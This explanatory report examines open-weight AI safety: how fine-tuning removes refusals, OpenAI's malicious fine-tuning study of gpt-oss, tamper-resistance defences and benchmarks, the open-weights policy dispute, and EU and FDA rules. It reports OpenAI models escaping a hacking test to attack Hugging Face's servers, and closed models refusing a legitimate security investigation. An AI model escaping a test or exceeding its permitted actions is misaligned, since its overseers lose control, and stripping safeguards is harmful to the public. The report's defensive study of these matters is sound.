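Tests give a better idea of what altered models will do. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without special hardware. The model then answered questions on dangerous subjects that it had previously refused to discuss. In tests by the newspaper and Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also gave advice on a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories about child abuse. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own thoroughly before launch. Meta declined to comment.

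A journalist's test with a few prompts can't show how consistent the effect is. Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. It scored each model out of 100, with higher scores for more consistent refusals and more weight on the most dangerous subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about causing mass casualties.

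Three in five models failed the test. As released, open-weight and closed models scored about the same, so publishing the weights did not in itself mean worse safety training. But every model whose refusals had been removed failed. The score of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 fell from 97 to around 3 after its refusals were removed.

Some people could get harmful answers without an altered model. An open-weight model helped the testers seven to eight times as often when they said they were researchers as when they said they were terrorists. With an altered model, the user doesn't need to invent a cover story, and the model keeps answering if the questions become more explicit.

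Tech Against Terrorism says that its score, like the one in TamperBench, doesn't measure whether anyone could act on an answer. Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, argues that removing refusals doesn't automatically make a model harmful, because refusals also block legitimate work.

Samuel Hunter, the terrorism researcher who spoke to NPR, worries more about altered models encouraging their users than about the instructions they might give. He describes a "bubbly persona" that tells someone it's a great idea to build a bomb. For an isolated person already drifting towards violence, encouragement could matter more than technical accuracy, and a test that only checks whether the model supplied the information would miss that encouragement.

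### OpenAI retrains its own model for harm

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers usually reported how often a new open-weight model refused harmful requests, but that a determined attacker would remove those refusals. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

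The imagined attacker had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its best training methods to simulate this attacker, and did not release the resulting models.

The researchers wanted to know whether the retrained models would reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats, and whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other models. For comparison, they used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to simulate a user who had got around its safeguards.

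Fine-tuning made a considerable difference in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored higher than the human experts, whose score the researchers put at about 20%. It improved partly because it answered the questions and partly because it was more capable. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had given it extra data for that task.

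The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was about level with the best of the three open-weight models on one test, slightly ahead on another, and indistinguishable from all three on the long questions. On the fourth test it was clearly ahead, but so was gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

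This comparison probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. Wallace's team had not fine-tuned the other open-weight models for harm, so gpt-oss's lead of a few points may partly reflect that extra training. An attacker could have trained DeepSeek's model in a similar way.

Fine-tuning had a much smaller effect on cybersecurity performance. The researchers tested the models on problems from security competitions, in which contestants break into a prepared system to find hidden text, and on larger simulated networks that require a series of steps. Fine-tuning improved the score on professional-level competition problems only slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. In the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

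Removing refusals could not help here, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional problems would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching through published code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

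OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this fine-tuning had not brought the model to High in either field. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, which is a reason for caution, although SecureBio's tests provide some independent support. The study is still better evidence than a refusal rate, because OpenAI tested something close to what a well-funded attacker would have. The refusal rate of an open-weight model describes a version that the attacker can replace.

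### Why the verdict belongs to August 2025

The absolute part of OpenAI's conclusion is that its researchers could not push gpt-oss to High with the methods they tried. Those methods may improve, because people will keep finding new ways to use and retrain the model even though its released weights stay the same. Wallace and colleagues say that better software around the model, or further pretraining on the biological data OpenAI had left out, might have produced stronger results.

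The relative part is that releasing gpt-oss added little to the existing risk. This added risk, or marginal risk, depends on what else was available in August 2025, and therefore on the three open-weight models in the comparison.

A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a novice with a search engine has a 2% chance of succeeding at some dangerous task, and that the best existing open-weight model raises it to 3%. A new model that raises it to 3.5% adds half a percentage point over the existing model, but one and a half points over the search engine. If nine more models follow, each adding half a point to the one before, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of half a point, even though the novice's chance of success has risen from 3% to 8%.

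Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger, cautioning that a series of releases could gradually take open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release making a clear difference. They recommend also considering absolute risk. Their finding that gpt-oss was no better than o3 placed it behind the best closed systems of the time, because OpenAI had begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a few weeks before gpt-oss was released. Open-weight models have since had more than a year to catch up.

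The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually measured in months. If a closed model first reaches a certain score in January and an open-weight model matches it in September, the gap is eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the gap at less than one year, according to WXXI News. The Financial Times puts the historical gap at six to twelve months. Tech Against Terrorism reports that some altered models are only months behind the frontier. Researchers told CBS News that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

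These estimates are broadly consistent, but a single number of months doesn't show how much the gap varies between tasks. A model can match last year's best model on a popular test and still be much worse at long, unfamiliar work. Developers also know which tests people use for comparisons and can train for them.

The cybersecurity result for gpt-oss should not reassure anyone about newer models. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its closed model Claude Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, one with similar abilities would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and the gap in cybersecurity may differ from the average. But if such a model appears, past experience suggests that someone will publish a version without refusals within days.

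### The dispute over marginal risk

In July 2026, technology companies argued publicly over how much open weights add to the risk. Parts of the Trump administration had been considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July companies published an open letter defending open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. PPC Land reported 77 a few days later, and there were more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the letter's full text.

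The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", among them altered versions that are difficult to trace or reverse. They still think a ban would be the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that many independent researchers can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it.

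They also dispute that closed models are a safe alternative. Outsiders may be unable to detect a closed model's failures, somebody may break into it, and if an economy relies on a few such models, the failure of one could do widespread damage. On this view, a fair estimate of the marginal risk of open weights has to subtract the attacks they help to prevent and the dangers of depending on closed models.

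Anthropic did not sign. In his 27 July reply, Amodei writes that the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and describes those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

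Amodei's main disagreement with the signatories is that they expect wide access to help defenders, while he thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might enable someone to turn a virus into a weapon quickly with easily obtained materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He also doubts that publishing a model's weights necessarily makes it easier to develop safeguards.

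The two sides may both be right about different fields. A model that finds software flaws can be very useful to defenders, because a company can sometimes repair a flaw and send the correction to millions of computers within days. Nobody can vaccinate a population that fast, so evidence from cybersecurity, the source of most of the signatories' examples, can't settle the question for biology.

The best recent example on their side happened in the same month. OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face's servers. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a leading commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Jernite cites this as a case of refusals blocking a helpful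 use, because the closed models mistook the investigation for an attack.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that another company's safeguards can't block. It is weaker evidence for removing a model's refusals, since nothing in these accounts suggests that Hugging Face had to alter GLM 5.2. A developer of closed models could also have helped by giving known security teams a less restricted version, though perhaps not quickly enough for a company in the middle of an attack. We also can't tell from one successful investigation how often attackers benefit from the same models.

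Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, Hugging Face hosts them, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI also signed, although they offer mostly closed models, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain who took which side.

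Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and the model's own misbehaviour, and small developers' less capable models would be exempt. He would use the results to judge whether open weights add to the danger. Sacks objects that such a regulator, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues of models awaiting approval. He also warns that it would put the United States at a disadvantage because China would not adopt the same rules (Fortune, 2026). Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

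For an open-weight model, the value of such a test would depend on which version the testers examined. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the questions about biological threats, and a regulator who tested only that version would have learned almost nothing about what the model could do after someone else retrained it. OpenAI needed its best training methods and a large computing budget to find out. A regulator would need similar resources for every capable open-weight model, and would have to repeat the work as retraining methods improved.

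## Can a model be made to keep its safeguards when others retrain it?

A developer can make safeguards harder to remove, but for open-weight models, outside testers have so far defeated most of the defences they have examined closely. Safeguards are much more likely to survive when the person fine-tuning the model wants to keep them, or when the developer runs the fine-tuning itself.

### Before, during or after fine-tuning

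Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Before release, a developer can train the model so that its safeguards are harder to undo. During fine-tuning, whoever runs it can mix refusals into the new data or limit how much the weights change. Afterwards, somebody can repair a damaged model by training it further or editing its weights.

People who download an open-weight model fine-tune it on their own computers, so they decide whether to use a defence that acts during or after fine-tuning. A careful hospital might use one, but a person who wants to remove the model's refusals will not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, points out that users can also easily switch off any separate filter that comes with the weights. Only what the developer did to the weights before release is part of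 every copy, and users can still try to train it away.

### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model until it behaves well in its current state. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained models to behave well after an attack. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attacks during training, as described in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). In outline, TAR repeats four steps.

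1. Pick an attack from a prepared collection.
2. Carry out that attack on the current model, as several steps of harmful fine-tuning.
3. Measure how harmful the attacked model is.
4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the attack would do less damage.

The quantity that this training tries to reduce is

L(θ) = E[h(attack(θ))]

Here θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, h is the measured harm, and E is the average over the attacks in the collection.

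Suppose two versions of a model both give harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests. After a simulated attack, the rate rises to 80% for one version and 30% for the other. Ordinary safety training does not favour either version, because they behave equally well before the attack, but TAR favours the one that ends up at 30%.

The average in the formula is also a weakness. If three simulated attacks raise the rate to 10%, 20% and 90%, the average is 40%, but a real attacker needs only the attack that reaches 90%. The attacker may also think of an attack that was never in the collection.

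Tamirisa's team tried 26 different attacks on the model's biosecurity safeguards and 24 each on its chemical security and cybersecurity safeguards, normally with 500 fine-tuning steps per attack. Most of the attacks removed the older safeguards tested for comparison. TAR withstood a wide range of attacks, but it protected unevenly against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones. The team took this as a reason to test such defences extensively before relying on them.

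### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Ten examples can undo a model's refusals because the model already has the knowledge it was refusing to share. If it had never learned the subject, an attacker would have to teach it, which should take far more data and training. A developer can try to keep the model from learning the subject by filtering the text used in pretraining.

1. Choose the subjects to leave out, such as biological weapons.
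2. Search the pretraining text for documents on those subjects and remove them.
3. Pretrain a new model on what remains.
4. Fine-tune the finished model on the missing subject, to see how much training it takes to put the knowledge back.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Casper and colleagues report in their review that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, greatly reduced what the model knew about biological risks, and left it able to resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. O'Brien is also an author of the review, so this is not an outside assessment. Still, the reported resistance is much greater than developers get from "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Attackers have consistently reversed unlearning within dozens of steps.

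The filter also removed many harmless documents, which is hard to avoid when dangerous documents are rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 19,980 harmless ones, and 50 dangerous ones still get through. A stricter filter would catch more of those 50 but would probably also deprive the model of more ordinary biology.

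Filtering doesn't stop a model from using text it is given. O'Brien's team found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. This is the same in-context learning that let a model work out a stranger's walking speed, and it requires no retraining. A model that can search the web might find such documents itself. It may search badly, as people do in fields they know nothing about, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

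The method also works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that leaving out a whole field of science can give lasting protection, but leaving out a narrow topic does not. Removing toxic text also doesn't give a model a lasting tendency to avoid toxicity, since that is more a matter of behaviour than knowledge. The method is hard to apply to cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

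Filtering doesn't always work, even in biology. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and the review classifies that filtering as ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it's hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run and would then have to pretrain the model again.

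Some researchers would go further and teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who got past its refusals would receive wrong instructions. At present, the false beliefs don't reliably carry over to related questions, and changing one belief can disturb others. I also worry about what else a model learns from being trained to give wrong answers, because training GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field led it to give malicious answers in others.

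### What outside tests find

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Part of this gap may arise because one figure counts steps and the other counts examples. A step usually uses a batch of examples. With 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples make about 313 steps, which is "several hundred", but 50,000 make about 1,560, so a difference would remain. Hossain and colleagues cite the same comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the review's wording supports.

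TamperBench avoids this problem because Hossain's team attacked every model in the same way. It tested five protected versions of Llama 3, and most of the defences failed to reduce harm after tampering. One defence, called CRL, gave some protection against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model with CRL had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. CRL made no difference against malicious tampering, after which both models averaged 0.85.

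TAR did better, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the model defended with TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few people would choose a model that had lost so much ability, and a developer with commercial rivals would be unlikely to release one.

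The team then applied seven defences itself, each to three models. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and the average harm score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Four others left the harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both chat models tested. The seventh, TAR, lowered the harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

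Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues adjusted two of them to resist a milder attack that used much less training and only a small share of harmful data. In the best case, with a defence called Booster, Qwen3-8B's harm score after the mild attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still produced scores of at least 0.82 in every case. A defence like Booster might therefore protect a business whose training data contains a few bad examples, even if it can't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

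None of these results apply to filtered pretraining data. Casper is an author of both the benchmark and the review, so the two are not fully independent. But the benchmark's code is public, so the inventor of a defence can check the results.

### Why developers' own tests look better

The inventors of a defence choose which attacks to test it against, and they will naturally think of the ones they designed it to resist. Casper and colleagues note that methods like TAR train models against only a narrow class of tampering. They also list changes besides fine-tuning that can weaken safeguards, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, which nobody has yet studied systematically alongside these defences.

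Attackers can also try many variants of an attack. If each variant had a 5% chance of defeating a defence, independently of the others, a researcher who tested only one would probably report that the defence held. Trying 40, as Hossain's team did for each pair of model and attack, would give a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87% chance of finding at least one that works. The true figure would be lower because real variants resemble one another, but a handful of failed attacks is still weak evidence that a defence is sound.

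A third difficulty is that researchers measure success differently. Hossain and colleagues compared four well-known defences and found no common set of tests for either harm or usefulness. Unless a study carefully tests how a defence affects the model's general ability, a model that has become too incompetent to help anyone can look safe.

Many developers of open-weight models publish no tests of how durable their safeguards are. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. They warn that without common tests, developers might be tempted to add superficial safeguards that perform well in evaluations.

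No known safeguard is permanent, so a sound test would estimate how much work and money it takes to remove one. According to the review, anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so a defence can only make removal more laborious. Removal may still take little work, since even thousands of training steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, especially for a subject that the developer has filtered out, but researchers don't yet know how much it would slow an attacker down.

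### Helping careful users keep the safeguards

Researchers have tried several defences that act during fine-tuning. Most organisations that fine-tune a model don't want to make it less safe, so they would accept such a defence if its drawbacks were small.

Replay is the simplest. The model forgets how to refuse because nothing in the new data reminds it, so replay mixes in some of the old safety examples. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, got the best overall results from a version that also stores the original model's scores for each possible next token. During fine-tuning, the model minimises

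loss on the new task + λ · (current scores − stored scores)²

The second term is an average over the stored safety examples, and λ sets its weight. If the original model gave a token that begins a refusal a score of 4 and the score has drifted to 2.5, that token adds (2.5 − 4)² = 2.25 to the penalty, so the loss now rises when the model becomes less likely to refuse.

The researchers safety-trained the 7-billion-weight base version of Llama 2, then fine-tuned it on three harmless tasks. The table shows how often it complied with harmful requests afterwards and how well it did the tasks.

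| Task | Harmful compliance: ordinary | Harmful compliance: replay | Task score: ordinary | Task score: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8% | 22.0% |
| Judging film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Python programming | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7% | 18.9% |

Replay also worked when some of the user's data was harmful. When 30% of the mathematics data was harmful, compliance was 84.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8% with replay. The method needed few safety examples. In a test with 10% harmful data, compliance was 2.3% with 250 safety examples and 3.5% with 50.

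In the same test, fine-tuning with replay made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. It refused 14.4% of them, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A hospital might well turn the protection off if its assistant refused one in seven harmless questions about overdoses. A rival method kept the model's internal activity on the new data close to the original model's. With this method, the model refused only 3.0% of the harmless requests, but it complied with 55.6% of harmful requests when harmful examples reached 20% of the data.

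Replay requires a stock of safety examples, which a small company may not have. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues avoid this need in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) by leaving out the examples in the user's own data that do the most damage. They noticed that examples with large gradients weakened safeguards more than others. Similarly, in the walking model at a weight of 10.8, the runner's gradient is 38.4 and the walker's is −9.6, so one step on the runner moves the weight four times as far as one step on the walker.

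In a language model, the examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, unlike the long replies the model had learned to give.

1. Calculate the loss on every example and discard those where it is unusually low or high.
2. Calculate the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on four subjects in a row and averaged the results over the stages. Their method of selecting training examples reduced compliance with harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, and from 44.2% to 18.3% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Choosing examples at random gave 31.1% and 31.9%, so most of the benefit came from which examples they used rather than from using fewer. The models learned their tasks about as well as before, but the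 method needed 51% more computing, and the results varied a lot between stages, especially for Llama. Even 10.2% is far above the 0.5% that replay achieved, although the two studies used different models and tests.

Other researchers limit how the model itself may change. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from a single layer, which multiplies its incoming numbers h by its weights W. Leaving out a factor for the layer's other operations, a small change in its output is roughly

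Δy ≈ W · Δh + ΔW · h

The output can therefore change because the weights W have changed or because the input h has changed. If W is 2 and h is 3, the output is 6. Raising only h to 4 gives 8, and raising only W to 3 gives 9. For the same prompt, h can change only if weights elsewhere in the model have changed. This matters in practice because the team's limit on weights covers only certain parts of each layer.

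That limit permits only changes that barely affect the layer's response to harmful prompts. Suppose harmful prompts always reach a layer as the numbers (1, 0) and ordinary ones as (1, 1). Fine-tuning may then change the second weight, which a harmful prompt multiplies by zero, but not the first. The method also uses a sparse autoencoder, like the one in OpenAI's study of misalignment, to find internal patterns linked to refusals, and penalises changes to them. The two parts together mostly did better than either alone, but training the autoencoder takes considerable computing, and the team tested the method only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

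All these methods make damage less likely but don't rule it out. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee. The researchers calculate a region of weights in which the model provably meets a chosen standard, then move any update that falls outside the region back to its edge.

For the walking model, the standard might be that the estimate for the 24-minute walk stays within 3 minutes of the truth. The estimate is twice the weight, so any weight from 10.5 to 13.5 meets the standard. The runner's training step would move the weight from 10.8 to 8.88, which is too low, so the method puts it back to 10.5. The model then estimates 21 minutes for the walk, which just meets the standard. It also estimates 21 minutes for the 12-minute run, so it has learned very little about running.

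The safe region is easy to find when a model has one weight. In a deep network, the method has to use cautious estimates of how far the output could move, and these get looser with every layer, so the safe region can shrink until the early layers can barely change. The experiments used image classifiers and classifiers for text such as hate speech, which are much simpler than a chatbot. The guarantee is also only as good as the standard, and nobody has a formula for "behaves safely" to replace "within 3 minutes".

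### What a fine-tuning service can do

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer can apply any of these methods without asking the customer. Alssum and colleagues designed their experiments for this situation, in which the developer has the safety examples and runs the training, and the customer supplies only the data. The developer can also act before training, after it, and while the customised model is in use.

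A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model can screen their data for harmful examples before training. Screening catches careless customers and unsophisticated attackers, but determined people can evade it. Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised data as an unsolved problem.

After training, the provider can run the same safety tests on the original model and the customised one, and refuse to deploy the customised one if it does clearly worse. Because the provider is testing the trained model rather than the data, it can catch damage from data that seemed harmless. The tests need to cover more than refusals, and they could still miss a secret trigger phrase like the one Qi's team used. The provider also has to pay for thorough testing for every customer, rather than once for a single released model.

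The provider can also verify its customers' identities, as banks do. It learns little this way about what they intend to do with a model, but the checks make it harder for banned customers to return under another name. Casper and colleagues mention such checks alongside monitoring for misuse and enforcing terms of use.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first let customers fine-tune the closed version through such a service, watch what they do with it, and then improve the safeguards or reconsider the release. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer should not normally restrict the training data at this stage, because it would learn more from seeing how people really try to misuse the model. The developer would have to do this before publishing the weights, because it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. When the review appeared, people were downloading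 gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

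## Who answers in law for a model that keeps learning or that someone else has changed?

If a system keeps learning after release, European and American rules mostly hold its developer responsible, and they let the developer get planned changes approved in advance. If someone else changes a model, who is responsible depends on how much computing power they used, what they want the model for, and whether anyone can find them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on both cases. It puts most duties on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name.

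### Learning that the developer planned

Apart from the systems it bans, the AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most strictly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product (as some medical software is) or a safety component of one, or its purpose can be on a list that covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

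Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets requirements for accuracy, data and human oversight, among others. For most purposes on the list, the provider does this assessment itself. After a "substantial modification", the law treats the system as a new one, which needs its own assessment. A change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose.

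Applied strictly, this rule would make it very hard to sell a system that keeps learning, because any update might require a new assessment. Article 43 therefore contains an exception, which *Recital 128* of the Act explains. When a system continues to "learn" after release, the resulting changes are not substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

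Suppose the walking model were a high-risk system. Its provider could declare that the weight will change as people record their walks but will stay between 10.5 and 13.5, the range in which the estimate for the 24-minute walk is off by at most 3 minutes. An update from 10.8 to 11.5 would then need no new assessment. The runner's update to 8.88 would fall outside the plan, so the software would have to block it or the provider would need a new assessment. Nobody can state safe limits for each of billions of weights, so the provider of a large model would have to set limits on test results instead, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of people.

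CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose software ranks job applicants. The retailer occasionally retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well it works for different groups. Whether this is routine maintenance or a substantial modification depends largely on which future changes the first assessment covered. If the retailer also starts using the software to assess employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, the change is probably substantial.

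Providers therefore have a reason to describe their plans as broadly as possible. A plan that allowed almost any change would defeat the purpose of the assessment, and in CERRE's reading, changes still have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The Commission has not yet decided which updates count as routine, and was still working on guidelines when CERRE's paper appeared in June 2026.

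Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become the data for later learning. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants are equally able, but the software shortlists 50 from one group and 40 from the other. The company hires only from the shortlist and retrains the software on the people it hired. The second group supplies fewer examples of success, so the next version may shortlist only 35 from that group. Each round of retraining could follow the declared plan exactly and still make the bias worse.

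A similar loop produced the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Article 15 would not have applied to that update, because a general chatbot is not high-risk unless someone offers it for a purpose on the high-risk list.

The rules also require each system to be assessed separately, which can miss problems in a chain of systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates the risk of an operation, and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthesia and to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's developer updates it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. Nobody has tested the alarm program with the new estimates, so it may work less well even though it hasn't been changed. No single system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so it is unclear who would have to reassess the combination.

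### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar method for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. In its guidance on AI software, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts.

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
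2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results an update must achieve before release.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for software that finds fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not cover a version that found only 90%. It also would not cover a version that had learned to look for tumours as well, because that would be a new use.

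The FDA itself reviews the plan, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a hiring system normally assesses its own plan. Many medical devices in Europe, however, need approval from an independent body. Both methods depend on the developer knowing what to test, which is realistic for fracture detection but much less so for a general model, because emergent misalignment can appear in subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning.

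### When the European rules take effect

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The table lists the new dates alongside those for general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not change.

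| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed purposes, such as hiring |
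| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect for its kind is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

This creates a problem for systems that keep learning. Suppose a company starts selling hiring software in November 2027 and the software keeps learning for years. It never had a conformity assessment, so there is no approved plan to compare its changes with. A regulator would have to decide when the accumulated learning amounted to a significant change in design, and the Omnibus contains no measure for that.

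### A third of the original computing power

When outsiders change a general-purpose model, they might become the provider of the modified version. The AI Act does not specify when this happens, so the European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

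A common rule of thumb gives an estimate of that amount. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradient. One example is a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, about the size of Meta's smaller Llama 3 models.

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
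- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

Fine-tuning on ten million tokens, roughly a hundred novels, uses 500,000 times less computing than the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 5 trillion tokens. A company that repeated the smaller job every day would get there after about 1,370 years, if the Commission added the jobs together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines do not settle whether it would, and advises companies to keep a running total.

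When a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. Even the lower figure is almost 70,000 times what the fine-tuning in the example uses.

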